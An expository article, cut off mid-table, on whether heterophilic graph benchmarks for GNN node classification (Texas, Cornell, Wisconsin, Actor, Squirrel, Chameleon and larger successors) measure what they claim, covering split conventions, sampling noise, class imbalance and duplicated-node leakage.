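# Heterophilic graph benchmarks for node classification, and whether they measure what they claim

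## Graph neural networks and the claim that heterophily defeats them

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations, web pages joined by hyperlinks, or bank accounts joined by payments. Node classification means predicting the classes of a graph's unlabelled nodes from the nodes' features, the edges, and the labels of the other nodes. The usual tool is a graph neural network (GNN), which repeatedly updates each node's representation by combining it with those of its neighbours. In many graphs, linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, which researchers call homophily. Heterophily means that linked nodes lack this tendency or tend to belong to different classes.

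Since 2020, many papers have claimed that ordinary GNNs fail on heterophilic graphs and have proposed specialised models to replace them. Most of the evidence came from six small datasets, which became the field's standard benchmark. Researchers disagree about whether high scores on those datasets, or on their successors, support the claim.

### Classifying the nodes of a graph

Kipf and Welling (2016) use a typical task in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, which introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN). The Cora dataset they used has 2,708 research papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper's features record which words it contains from a vocabulary of 1,433, and its class is one of seven research fields. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and used 500 others for validation and 1,000 for testing.

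Such a division is called a split. Researchers fit the network's weights to the training labels and use the validation labels to make choices such as the size of the hidden layer and when to stop training. They should use the test labels only at the end. Throughout training, the network has access to the test nodes' features and edges but not their labels.

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the others. If 97 of 100 accounts are honest, a model that labels every account honest scores 97% without identifying any of the dishonest ones. For two-class tasks like this, researchers often prefer ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking scores 50%, as does a model that gives every account the same score.

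One layer of a GCN computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right).$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the raw features. The matrix $\tilde A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, plus a 1 linking every node to itself. $\tilde D$ holds the number of links per node, $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The layer takes roughly an average of each node's representation and its neighbours', and multiplies the result by a single weight matrix. Kipf and Welling stacked two layers, so each prediction draws on nodes up to two steps away.

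GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, differs in one respect that turns out to matter a great deal. In its averaging version, a layer computes for node $v$

$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\left(W^{k}\left[\,h_v^{k-1} \;\|\; \mathrm{mean}\{h_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v)\}\right]\right),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $\|$ means placing two vectors end to end. (The original also samples a fixed number of neighbours and rescales the result to unit length.) One half of $W^k$ therefore multiplies the node's own representation and the other half multiplies the neighbours' average. The two can get different weights, even opposite signs. A GCN layer, having blended first, cannot do that.

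Without edges, $\tilde A$ contains only the links from each node to itself, and the GCN layer becomes $H^{(l+1)} = \sigma(H^{(l)}W^{(l)})$, a layer of an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP is a graph-free model, which classifies each node from that node's features alone. Comparing a GNN with an MLP therefore shows what the edges contribute, and on the early benchmarks they contributed a lot. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 55.9% for a two-layer network without the edges.

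### What averaging does to five papers

Suppose a graph has three biology papers (A, B and C) and two physics papers (D and E). Each has one feature, a score for how biological its vocabulary is. Paper A reads like physics even though it is a biology paper. In one version of the graph, A, B and C all cite one another and D cites E. In the other, every citation crosses between fields: A–D, A–E, B–D and C–E. The table uses plain averages in place of the exact GCN weights.

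| Paper | Field | Own score | Self and neighbours, same-field links | Self and neighbours, cross-field links | Neighbours only, cross-field links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | biology | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| B | biology | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| C | biology | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| D | physics | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.05 |
| E | physics | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.25 |

No cut-off on the papers' own scores separates the fields, because A scores between D and E. Averaging over same-field links separates them, putting all the biology papers at 0.5 and all the physics papers at −0.9. Averaging over cross-field links leaves A where it was and makes the other papers harder to separate. B and C were at least 1.8 above both physics papers before averaging, but afterwards B is only 0.1 above E.

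The last column gives the neighbours' average without blending in the paper's own score. This average separates the fields perfectly, but in reverse order. The cross-field links were therefore informative, and blending the two scores hid that information.

### The case for special designs

Citation graphs are homophilic because papers mostly cite their own field. In *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Zhu, Heimann and colleagues pointed to places where the opposite holds. Most links in a dating network join people of opposite gender, and fraudsters in online shops deal with accomplices more than with other fraudsters. Zhu and colleagues argued that standard GNNs (general-purpose ones such as GCN and GraphSAGE) do badly on heterophilic graphs because they average over neighbours and so assume homophily, and that such graphs therefore need designs of their own. This argument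 did much to make heterophily a research field.

Kipf and Welling offered GCN partly as a way to avoid assuming that linked nodes are similar. Older methods penalised a model for giving linked nodes different predictions, and Kipf and Welling objected that edges "need not necessarily encode node similarity". Zhu and colleagues argue, in effect, that averaging over neighbours brings the assumption back.

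Zhu and colleagues proposed three designs and combined them in a model called H2GCN. The first, ego-neighbour separation, keeps a node's own representation apart from its neighbours' average, as GraphSAGE already did. They proved that, for $C$ classes and $d$ neighbours per node, a layer that adds the node to its neighbours is less robust to deviations from the training data than one that leaves it out, whenever the share of same-class neighbours is below $(1-C+2d)/(2Cd)$. With five classes and 20 neighbours, the threshold is 0.18. But the theorem assumes that each node's features encode its class, in which case an MLP would already be perfect, so it is more useful for explaining why separation can help than for predicting whether it will.

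The second design averages separately over more distant nodes. H2GCN does this for nodes exactly two steps away. If a share $h$ of a node's neighbours have its class, and the rest fall evenly on the other classes with share $\rho = (1-h)/(C-1)$ each, then a node two steps away has the same class with probability $h^2+(C-1)\rho^2$ and any particular other class with probability $2h\rho+(C-2)\rho^2$. The difference is $(h-\rho)^2$, which is never negative, so on average the original node's class is at least as common at two steps as any other. How much this helps depends on the number of classes. At $h=0.1$, the probabilities are 82% and 18% with two classes, as in the dating example, but 21.3% and 19.7% with five, which provides almost no signal.

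The third design passes the output of every layer to the final classifier, whereas a GCN passes only the last layer's output. Repeated averaging makes neighbouring nodes increasingly alike. When most edges join nodes of different classes, this reduces the differences the classifier needs, but the outputs of earlier layers still contain them. Adding this design to a plain GCN raised its accuracy from 37.1% to 58.9% on a synthetic graph where one edge in ten joined nodes of the same class.

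That graph belonged to a series called syn-cora. Zhu and colleagues generated artificial graphs of 1,490 nodes in five classes, gave the nodes features from real Cora papers, and varied the share of same-class edges from none to all. They built a larger series, syn-products, in the same way from product data, and then tested on the six real datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, and for the real datasets the average rank among twelve methods, where lower is better. GAT, the graph attention network, is a standard GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

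| Model | syn-cora, 10% same-class edges | syn-cora, 70% | syn-products, 10% | Average rank, six real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 37.1 | 84.5 | 51.5 | 9.8 |
| GAT | 33.1 | 84.0 | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 72.9 | 85.1 | 74.0 | 5.0 |
| MLP | 74.9 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 6.2 |
| H2GCN (two rounds) | 76.9 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 4.0 |

GCN and GAT do collapse, and an MLP that ignores the edges easily beats both, but GraphSAGE, a standard GNN three years older than H2GCN, does not. These results suggest that the problem is blending a node's representation with those of its neighbours, which is a narrower conclusion than the one the field drew. On syn-cora, moreover, H2GCN leads the MLP by only two points, so even the best model gained little from the edges. An ablation on syn-products is consistent with this. Removing a node's own representation from one-round H2GCN cut its accuracy from 78.4%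 to 46.7%, while removing its immediate neighbours lowered it by about five points.

In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) disputed the middle step of the argument. In their toy graph, every blue node has feature 0, every orange node has feature 1, and every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. Averaging over neighbours swaps the two values, so the classes stay perfectly separable however many layers follow. More generally, they showed that a GCN can do well when nodes of the same class have similar neighbourhoods and nodes of different classes have different ones, especially when nodes have many neighbours. Zhu and colleagues' own results fit this, since H2GCN scored 83.4% on syn-products when no edges joined nodes of the same class and 80.0% when 10% did.

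The simple version of the claim is still repeated. *Graph Neural Networks for Graphs with Heterophily* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey since extended to March 2025, attributes the failure of most GNNs to a homophily assumption. It counts more than five times as many publications on the subject in 2022–2024 as in the five years before. *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* (2026) lists GraphSAGE among the models that assume homophily, even though the same passage mentions that GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from those of its neighbours.

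### What a heterophilic benchmark has to show

A specialised model's high score is evidence for special designs only if the graph is heterophilic. A raw count of same-class edges is not a reliable test of this, because it depends on class sizes. If 97% of nodes belong to one class, most edges will join nodes of the same class by chance.

The edges must also carry information that a model can use. Otherwise, the highest-scoring GNN is just the one that the edges harm least, and an MLP would do as well. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) made this a condition for the datasets they collected in *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, expecting GNNs to beat a graph-free model by a noticeable margin. The problem goes beyond heterophily. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, cite findings that methods which ignore the graph can outperform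 graph-based ones on popular datasets.

A third requirement is that the test have no leakage, which is information in the training data that reveals test answers and would not be available in real use. Node classification is prone to leakage because the test nodes are in the graph during training. If a test node is a copy of a training node, a model can match the two by their neighbours and copy the training node's label. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2020 that two of the six datasets, Squirrel and Chameleon, had many nodes with the same neighbours. Platonov and colleagues later traced much of this to duplicated nodes.

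The differences between models also have to exceed the noise. In *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026) kept each model fixed, redrew the split at random, and found that the homophily of the nodes in the test set explained between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy. Two papers that use different splits can therefore disagree about a model even if neither made a mistake. On Texas, one of the six datasets, Zhu and colleagues reported 82.4% for GraphSAGE, 82.2% for two-round H2GCN and 81.9% for the MLP, with standard deviations of about five or six points across splits. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking library, makes repeated runs and paired significance tests the default.

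Finally, the baselines must be well tuned. On the standard datasets, Zhu and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings for H2GCN, three for GCN and one for GAT. They reported 36.9% for GCN on Squirrel, against 37.9% for two-round H2GCN. Ma and colleagues tuned GCN further and got 54.5%. Both GCN results come from the version of Squirrel with the duplicates still in it, so they are weak evidence about which model handles heterophily better. But the gap between them is almost 18 points, far larger than most of the improvements reported for new models. *Position* (2025) describes it as common across graph learning for authors to tune the new architecture and compare it with outdated, untuned baselines. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted results from papers automatically and concluded that stale baselines and outdated datasets are a problem across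 the literature.

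## How the six standard datasets were built and how much their size can show

*Geom-GCN* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2020) brought the six datasets together to test a GNN that collects information from distant nodes as well as neighbours. The paper compared this GNN with GCN and GAT on the six datasets, which it called disassortative (an older term for heterophilic), and on three citation networks. Later papers usually kept the same labels and splits, so the choices made for one experiment have shaped results across the field.

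### Six datasets from three sources

Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin come from WebKB, Carnegie Mellon University's collection of web pages from university computer science departments. Each node is a page, each edge is a hyperlink, and the features record which of 1,703 words the page contains. People sorted the pages by hand into five classes: student, project, course, staff and faculty. Such graphs are likely to be heterophilic because students have more reason to link to a course or a supervisor than to another student.

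Actor is the actors-only part of a larger network of films, directors, actors and writers. An edge joins two actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page, and the features are keywords from Wikipedia pages. Pei and colleagues describe the classes only as five categories based on the words of each actor's Wikipedia page, so it is hard to know what a correct prediction means. Features and classes both come from Wikipedia text, yet Zhu and colleagues reported only a small correlation between them. The best models in their comparison reached about 36% accuracy.

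The nodes of Squirrel and Chameleon are Wikipedia articles on those two animals. Edges are links between articles, and each node's features show which nouns its article contains. Rozemberczki, Allen and Sarkar (2019), in *Multi-Scale Attributed Node Embedding*, built both graphs, along with a larger one about crocodiles that Pei and colleagues did not use.

The table shows node and edge counts from Pei and colleagues, and edge homophily (the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class) from Zhu and colleagues.

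| Dataset | Source | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Edge homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | WebKB | 183 | 309 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Cornell | WebKB | 183 | 295 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Wisconsin | WebKB | 251 | 499 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Actor | film network | 7,600 | 33,544 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Chameleon | Wikipedia articles | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Squirrel | Wikipedia articles | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | 0.22 |

Edge counts for the same dataset differ between papers. Zhu and colleagues count 198,493 edges in Squirrel and 26,752 in Actor, probably because they treated repeated links or link direction differently. Squirrel and Chameleon also exist in two versions with different edges, one on a website run by the graphs' creators and one in SNAP, Stanford's collection of network data. Pei and colleagues used the SNAP version, and others followed them.

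Platonov and colleagues objected that three sources cannot cover the range of heterophilic patterns in real data. The shared sources also distort averages. Zhu and colleagues' average rank over the six datasets gives half the weight to the three WebKB graphs, which together have 617 nodes, about 4% of the total. A model that suits small collections of wordy web pages therefore gets credit for three successes when it has arguably had one.

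### How monthly traffic became a class

Squirrel and Chameleon were originally regression datasets with no classes. Rozemberczki and colleagues took the articles from the December 2018 English Wikipedia and predicted the logarithm of each article's average monthly traffic. Their best methods explained about 66% of the variation on the chameleon graph and 35% on the squirrel graph.

Pei and colleagues turned this into a classification task by sorting the articles into five classes by traffic. Squirrel's classes have between 1,039 and 1,042 nodes, so each holds roughly a fifth of the articles, ranked by traffic. Chameleon's are less even, ranging from 387 to 521. Zhu and colleagues listed these "artificial classes" among the limitations of their data.

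Converting traffic into classes discards information about how much articles differ. Articles with almost the same traffic get different classes if a cutoff falls between them, and all articles in the top fifth share a class even if one has many times the traffic of another. Accuracy also ignores the order of the classes, so a model that puts a most-visited article in the second-highest group is penalized as much as one that puts it in the lowest.

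The cuts also affect how heterophilic the graphs look. An edge between articles in neighbouring fifths counts as joining different classes, just as an edge between the least and most visited articles does. With five equal classes, 20% of random edges would join articles of the same class, and in these two graphs 22% and 23% do. Their low edge homophily therefore mostly means that whether two articles link is only weakly related to whether they share a traffic group, not that popular articles avoid linking to each other.

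### Two conventions for splitting the nodes

Pei and colleagues wrote that they randomly assigned 60% of each class to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, and averaged results over ten such splits. But Zhu and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that the ten splits Pei and colleagues released contain 48% training, 32% validation and 20% test nodes. Researchers who download the files still use these fixed splits, while those who follow the paper's description draw their own at 60/20/20.

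Scores under the two conventions are not comparable, mainly because a 60% training set has a quarter more labels than a 48% one. On Texas, that is about 110 labelled pages instead of 88. Random-split experiments by Jami and colleagues (2026), which included all six datasets, give a rough measure of the effect. The seven models they trained on Actor all scored higher with 60% of the nodes for training than with half, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. A new method's claimed advantage is often no larger than that.

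The validation sets also differ in size. Texas has about 59 validation pages under one convention and 37 under the other, and a researcher using the smaller set is more likely to choose a setting that did well by luck. Models evaluated with the fixed files are all tested on the same nodes, whereas the test nodes differ between papers that draw their own splits.

In an early case of this mixing, Zhu and colleagues ran their own models on the released files but copied Geom-GCN's scores from the original paper. If Pei and colleagues ran the experiment as they described it, Geom-GCN had more training labels than the models it was compared with.

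### What 37 test nodes can show

A 20% test set on Texas has 37 pages, so each page is worth 2.7 percentage points. Suppose a model would classify a proportion $p$ of pages like these correctly. If its errors on different pages are independent, its measured accuracy on $n$ test pages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p=0.85$ and $n=37$, the standard error is 0.059, or about six points. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would score below 79% or above 91% about a third of the time.

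Pages in a graph are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation. The table compares the formula's estimate for the graph-free MLP in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with the standard deviation they observed across the ten fixed splits.

| Dataset | Test nodes | Value of one node (points) | MLP accuracy (%) | Standard error by the formula | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
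| Texas | 37 | 2.7 | 81.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Cornell | 37 | 2.7 | 81.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Wisconsin | 51 | 2.0 | 85.3 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Chameleon | about 456 | 0.2 | 46.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Squirrel | about 1,040 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Actor | 1,520 | 0.1 | 35.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The two columns on the right are close, so the number of test nodes is enough to account for most of the spread that papers report. (Duplicated pages in Squirrel and Chameleon mean that those two have fewer distinct test nodes than the table suggests.)

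Averaging over ten splits reduces the standard error less than it would if the test sets were independent. Ten Texas test sets contain 370 predictions, and dividing the six-point standard error of one test set by the square root of ten gives 1.9 points. That calculation assumes 370 different pages, but Texas has only 183. With random splits, each page appears in two of the ten test sets on average, and about 20 pages appear in none. The training sets also overlap, so the ten models resemble one another and tend to fail on the same pages, which means that testing a page again provides little new evidence.

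Averaging over enough splits removes the luck in which pages are chosen for a test set, so a researcher can measure a method's accuracy on these 183 pages quite precisely. But the claim for a new GNN is about heterophilic graphs, or at least about web pages like these, and for that purpose the 183 pages from one computer science department are themselves a sample. Even if every page is tested, the formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points at 85% accuracy, and more splits will not reduce it.

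Comparisons between two models can be somewhat more precise than this, because both models are tested on the same hard pages. The precision depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 10% of pages, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about $\sqrt{0.10/183}$, or 2.3 percentage points. A gap of less than four or five points on Texas could then easily be due to chance.

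Most of the interesting gaps between models are small. In Zhu and colleagues' results on Texas, GraphSAGE, two-round H2GCN and the MLP made 305, 304 and 303 correct predictions out of 370. GCN made only 220, 23 points behind GraphSAGE, and sampling noise cannot plausibly explain that gap. The WebKB graphs are too small to rank the models that do well, though they can show that a model does very badly on them.

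### A class with one page in it

The classes in the WebKB graphs are also very uneven in size. Platonov and colleagues counted 33, 1, 18, 101 and 30 pages in the five classes of Texas. Cornell has 38, 16, 30, 82 and 17, and Wisconsin has 10, 70, 118, 32 and 21.

One class in Texas contains only one page, so no split can put examples of that class in both the training and test sets. Texas is therefore a four-class problem in practice.

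The class imbalance also makes weak models look better than they are. Labelling every page in Texas with the largest class scores 55%, only three or four points below the 59.5% for GCN and 58.4% for GAT in Zhu and colleagues' results. A model that classified the two largest classes perfectly and got all the remaining pages wrong would still score 73%.

The usual remedy, averaging the accuracies of all classes so that small ones count as much as large ones, would increase the noise on these graphs. A 20% test set contains about four pages from the 18-page class in Texas and two from the 10-page class in Wisconsin, so one page would change the accuracy on its class by about 25 points in Texas and 50 in Wisconsin.

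### Larger graphs that few specialised models could use

*Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (Lim, Hohne and colleagues, 2021) criticised the six datasets for their small size, narrow range of applications and large variation between splits. It introduced seven replacements, the largest of which has 384 times as many nodes as Actor.

| Dataset | Kind of graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | What the model predicts | Edge homophily |
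|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn94 | social network | 41,554 | 1,362,229 | 2 | reported gender | 0.47 |
| Pokec | social network | 1,632,803 | 30,622,564 | 2 | reported gender | 0.45 |
| arXiv-year | paper citations | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 5 | year of publication | 0.22 |
| snap-patents | patent citations | 2,923,922 | 13,975,788 | 5 | year granted | 0.07 |
| genius | social network | 421,961 | 984,979 | 2 | whether an account carries a certain mark | 0.62 |
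| twitch-gamers | social network | 168,114 | 6,797,557 | 2 | whether an account has mature content | 0.55 |
| wiki | Wikipedia articles | 1,925,342 | 303,434,860 | 5 | page views | 0.39 |

Size solves the sampling problem. A 20% test set on arXiv-year would have about 34,000 papers and a standard error below 0.3 points.

Most of these graphs already existed, and Lim and colleagues made some of them heterophilic by choosing new labels. The arXiv-year graph comes from the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of large graph datasets, where the task is to predict a paper's subject. With subjects as labels, the graph is strongly homophilic, like other citation graphs. Lim and colleagues replaced the subject with the year of publication, grouped into five classes. Papers cite earlier work, so many citations now connect papers in different classes. Heterophily therefore depends on the choice of labels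 as well as on the graph's structure.

Penn94 and Pokec use gender as the label, and their edge homophily is a little under one half, roughly what random friendships would give with two equally large classes. Lim and colleagues therefore called their graphs "non-homophilous", a term that covers both graphs where links mostly join nodes with different labels and graphs where links are unrelated to the label.

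A person's friends may still reveal gender indirectly. Some people have mostly male friends and others mostly female ones, whatever their own gender, so two people with a friend in common can be more likely to share a gender than two friends are. An older method called LINK can use this pattern. It ignores the features and, for each class, adds up a learned weight for every neighbour. If a user's labelled friends are mostly women, training gives that user a large weight for "woman", which counts towards the prediction for every other friend. Lim and colleagues combined LINK with an MLP on the features to make LINKX, which gave the best results overall in their experiments.

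They compared 14 methods, but many heterophily-specific models need too much memory or computation to run on graphs of this size. H2GCN is one example, because it averages over two-step neighbours. The average Pokec user has about 38 links. If every user had that many and their friends' other links never overlapped, each user would have nearly 1,400 two-step neighbours, and the whole graph would have over a billion pairs of nodes two steps apart. Geom-GCN needs about eight times as much computation per node as GCN. *New Benchmarks for Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021), a forerunner of the larger collection, had already found that some methods ran into memory problems on bigger graphs.

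Researchers usually train on a large graph in pieces. Lim and colleagues found that this substantially reduced accuracy on their datasets, perhaps because cutting up the graph removes some of the more distant connections that these tasks depend on. LINKX avoids this by treating each node's list of neighbours as an ordinary row of data, so it can train on a batch of nodes without discarding any of their links.

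The seven graphs therefore tested scalable methods well but did little to show whether specialised GNNs beat standard ones. Platonov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GNN researchers had not widely adopted these graphs, and kept their own replacement graphs below 50,000 nodes so that most specialised models could run on them.

### Better splits for the same small graphs

The small datasets are still used. *Geometric Evolution Graph Convolutional Networks* (2026), which proposes a model that reweights edges using a notion of curvature, reports results on Texas and Wisconsin. It remarks on the large standard deviations of competing methods, such as 5.4 and 5.8 points on Wisconsin. With 51 test pages, however, sampling alone produces a standard error of five to seven points for any accuracy between 50% and 85%, so deviations of this size do not suggest that the competing methods are unstable.

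Jami and colleagues tried to reduce the noise with a different way of choosing splits. The standard remedy outside graph learning is class stratification, which gives every test set the same mix of classes. They argued that this is not enough for graphs because nodes of the same class can have very different neighbourhoods, and accuracy in their random splits had varied with the homophily of the test nodes.

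Their procedure, HpStrat, first computes the share of each node's neighbours that belong to the node's own class. It sorts the nodes into ten equal-width bins by that share and groups the nodes in each bin by class. It then assigns the nodes in each group to four folds in turn, starting with whichever fold has the fewest nodes. Each fold serves once as the test set, with another for validation and the remaining two for training. Every node is therefore tested exactly once, which avoids the overlapping test sets of the usual ten splits.

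They compared HpStrat with random folds and class-stratified folds on 15 datasets and seven models, ranking the three methods from least to most variation in accuracy between folds. HpStrat had an average rank of 1.49, against 2.20 for class stratification and 2.31 for random folds, and gave the least variation on 13 of the 15 datasets. Because a standard deviation computed from four folds is very noisy, they repeated the experiment with six random seeds and got similar average ranks of 1.53 for HpStrat and 2.34 for random folds.

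Wisconsin and Actor were the two exceptions. Most of their nodes have few or no neighbours of the same class and fall into the lowest bins, so HpStrat has little to balance and behaves almost like class stratification. This significantly limits its usefulness for heterophily research, since strongly heterophilic graphs are likely to have most of their nodes in those bins.

The choice of splits also changed which model ranked first on eight of the 15 datasets. This is a reason to be cautious about close rankings, but the models were not tuned for each dataset, and some scores are strange. With random folds, for example, GCN scored 28.7% on Texas, about half of what a model would get by always choosing the largest class. Either the models fitted the data badly or the metric gave small classes extra weight.

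Ranks also don't show how much noise is left. On Cora, which has about 15 times as many nodes as Texas, HpStrat reduced the standard deviation of H2GCN's accuracy from 2.9 points to 0.4. On Texas, the standard deviation fell only from 14.3 points to 13.7. Balanced folds can make the test sets more alike, but Texas has only 183 pages, so each test set is still small.

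## Duplicated pages in Squirrel and Chameleon

Squirrel and Chameleon have hundreds of test nodes in each split, so sampling noise is a smaller problem than on the WebKB graphs. Their main defect is that more than half of their nodes appear to be copies of other nodes. Platonov and colleagues discovered this when they noticed groups of articles with exactly the same traffic and neighbours. One group in Squirrel has 48 articles, all with average monthly traffic of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. One group in Chameleon has 92 articles, all with traffic of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours.

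Some articles in a real graph, such as short pages on closely related species, will have the same neighbours. But dozens of them are very unlikely to have exactly the same traffic by chance, because traffic in these datasets is a whole number between 0 and about 850,000.

### Why the copies look like errors

Two other patterns suggest that something went wrong when the data was collected or processed. The duplicates link to other pages, but no page links to them. And for almost every group of duplicates, there is exactly one page with the same traffic and outgoing links that does have incoming links. Platonov and colleagues suggest that this page is the real article and that the others should not be in the dataset. This is a hypothesis, since they did not trace how the copies got there. The copies can also have different features, so they are not just repeated rows in a file.

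The direction of the links is a little odd. SNAP's *Wikipedia Article Networks*, the page that distributes the raw data, lists the networks as undirected, and Platonov and colleagues describe the edges as mutual links. If the links are mutual, no page should have outgoing links but no incoming ones. Either the links are not mutual, or the direction partly reflects the order in which the files list the two ends of each link.

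Platonov and colleagues released filtered versions of both datasets. Their rule removes a node if it has no incoming links and another node has the same traffic and outgoing links. In a typical group of duplicates, this keeps the one page with incoming links and removes the rest. If no page in a group has incoming links, the rule as stated removes them all, so the filtered versions may lack a few real articles.

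| | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the original | 5,201 | 2,277 |
| Duplicates | 2,978 (57%) | 1,387 (61%) |
| Nodes in the filtered version | 2,223 | 890 |
| Largest class in the original | 1,042 (20%) | 521 (23%) |
| Largest class in the filtered version | 756 (34%) | 242 (27%) |

### How a copy gives away the answer

The standard splits do not keep duplicates together. Of the 48 matching Squirrel articles, an average split puts about 23 in the training set, 15 in the validation set and 10 in the test set. The classes come from traffic, so articles with identical traffic have the same class. A model can therefore classify the 10 test articles by matching their 15 links to those of the 23 training articles and copying the label, without learning how links relate to traffic.

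Small groups leak too. If each node has a 48% chance of being in the training set, a test node in a group of $k$ has at least one labelled twin with probability

$$1-0.52^{\,k-1}.$$

The table also gives the probabilities for researchers who draw their own splits with 60% of nodes for training.

| Size of group | Chance of a labelled twin, 48% training | Chance of a labelled twin, 60% training |
|---|---|---|
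| 2 | 48% | 60% |
| 3 | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The validation set also contains copies, so settings that make a model better at recognising them raise its validation accuracy. Researchers who tune carefully will therefore tend to choose those settings.

Some models can exploit the copies much more easily than others. The easiest way is to use a node's row of the adjacency matrix, which marks the pages it links to. Two copies have identical rows, so a method like LINK, which sums a learned weight for each neighbour, always gives them the same score.

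In the Squirrel group of 48, if training raises the weights of the 15 pages until the model classifies the 23 training copies correctly, the model also classifies the 10 test copies correctly. A row has thousands of columns, and few unrelated articles have the same pattern of links, so the row almost uniquely identifies the group.

Averaging the neighbours' features gives a GNN less precise information about which articles are copies. Copies still have the same average over the pages they link to, but articles with different links might have the same or nearly the same average. A GCN also mixes in the node's own features, which can differ between copies.

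Platonov and colleagues found that GraphSAGE's accuracy in Squirrel was 51.7% on duplicates and 34.7% on the remaining pages. In Chameleon, it was 74.9% on duplicates and 46.2% on the remaining pages. Leakage can also affect the lower figures, because the remaining pages include the presumed real article from each group of duplicates, and such an article in the test set can have copies in the training set.

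These figures are inconsistent with the same paper's comparison of 17 models. Weighted by the number of pages, they imply an overall accuracy of 44.4% on Squirrel and 63.7% on Chameleon, but GraphSAGE scored 35.8% and 50.2% in the comparison. The two experiments must have differed in some way that Platonov and colleagues do not explain.

Link direction is a likely reason the two sets of figures differ. The 17-model comparison treated the graphs as directed and built the standard GNNs with DGL, a software library. In DGL, information normally flows from the linking page to the page it links to. Copies have no incoming links, so they would receive nothing from their neighbours, and GraphSAGE would have to classify them from their own features. Consistent with this, GraphSAGE beat a network that ignores the graph by only 2.0 points on Squirrel and 0.7 on Chameleon. If the separate figures came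 from a run in which information flowed both ways, copies would have had identical neighbour averages, which would explain the higher accuracy. Until someone confirms this, the two sets of figures should not be combined.

### Seventeen models before and after filtering

Platonov and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet, six standard GNNs or close variants of them, and eight heterophily-specific models. ResNet here is a graph-free network with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They used the ten standard splits for the original datasets and removed the duplicates from those splits for the filtered ones. The table gives each model's mean accuracy in percent and its rank among the 17.

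| Model | How it uses the graph | Squirrel, original → filtered | Rank | Chameleon, original → filtered | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | does not use it | 33.9 → 36.6 | 12 → 7 | 49.5 → 36.7 | 12 → 14 |
| ResNet+SGC | smooths features along edges in advance | 34.4 → 38.4 | 11 → 5 | 49.9 → 41.0 | 11 → 2 |
| ResNet+adj | adds adjacency rows to the features | 65.5 → 38.4 | 2 → 4 | 71.1 → 38.7 | 2 → 12 |
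| GCN | blends a node with its neighbours | 39.1 → 39.5 | 6 → 2 | 50.2 → 40.9 | 10 → 3 |
| GraphSAGE | keeps a node and its neighbours separate | 35.8 → 36.1 | 9 → 9 | 50.2 → 37.8 | 9 → 13 |
| GAT | learns a weight for each neighbour | 32.2 → 35.6 | 14 → 11 | 45.0 → 39.2 | 16 → 9 |
| GAT-sep | GAT with ego-neighbour separation | 35.7 → 35.5 | 10 → 13 | 50.2 → 39.3 | 8 → 8 |
| GT | graph transformer, with a more flexible weighting than GAT | 31.6 → 36.3 | 15 → 8 | 44.9 → 38.9 | 17 → 11 |
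| GT-sep | GT with ego-neighbour separation | 36.1 → 36.7 | 8 → 6 | 50.3 → 40.3 | 7 → 5 |
| H2GCN | adds separate two-step averages | 29.5 → 35.1 | 17 → 15 | 46.3 → 26.8 | 15 → 16 |
| CPGNN | learns how compatible each pair of classes is | 30.9 → 30.0 | 16 → 16 | 48.8 → 33.0 | 13 → 15 |
| GPR-GNN | learns a weight, possibly negative, for each distance | 33.4 → 39.0 | 13 → 3 | 47.3 → 39.9 | 14 → 6 |
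| FSGNN | selects among neighbourhood features computed in advance | 68.9 → 35.9 | 1 → 10 | 77.9 → 40.6 | 1 → 4 |
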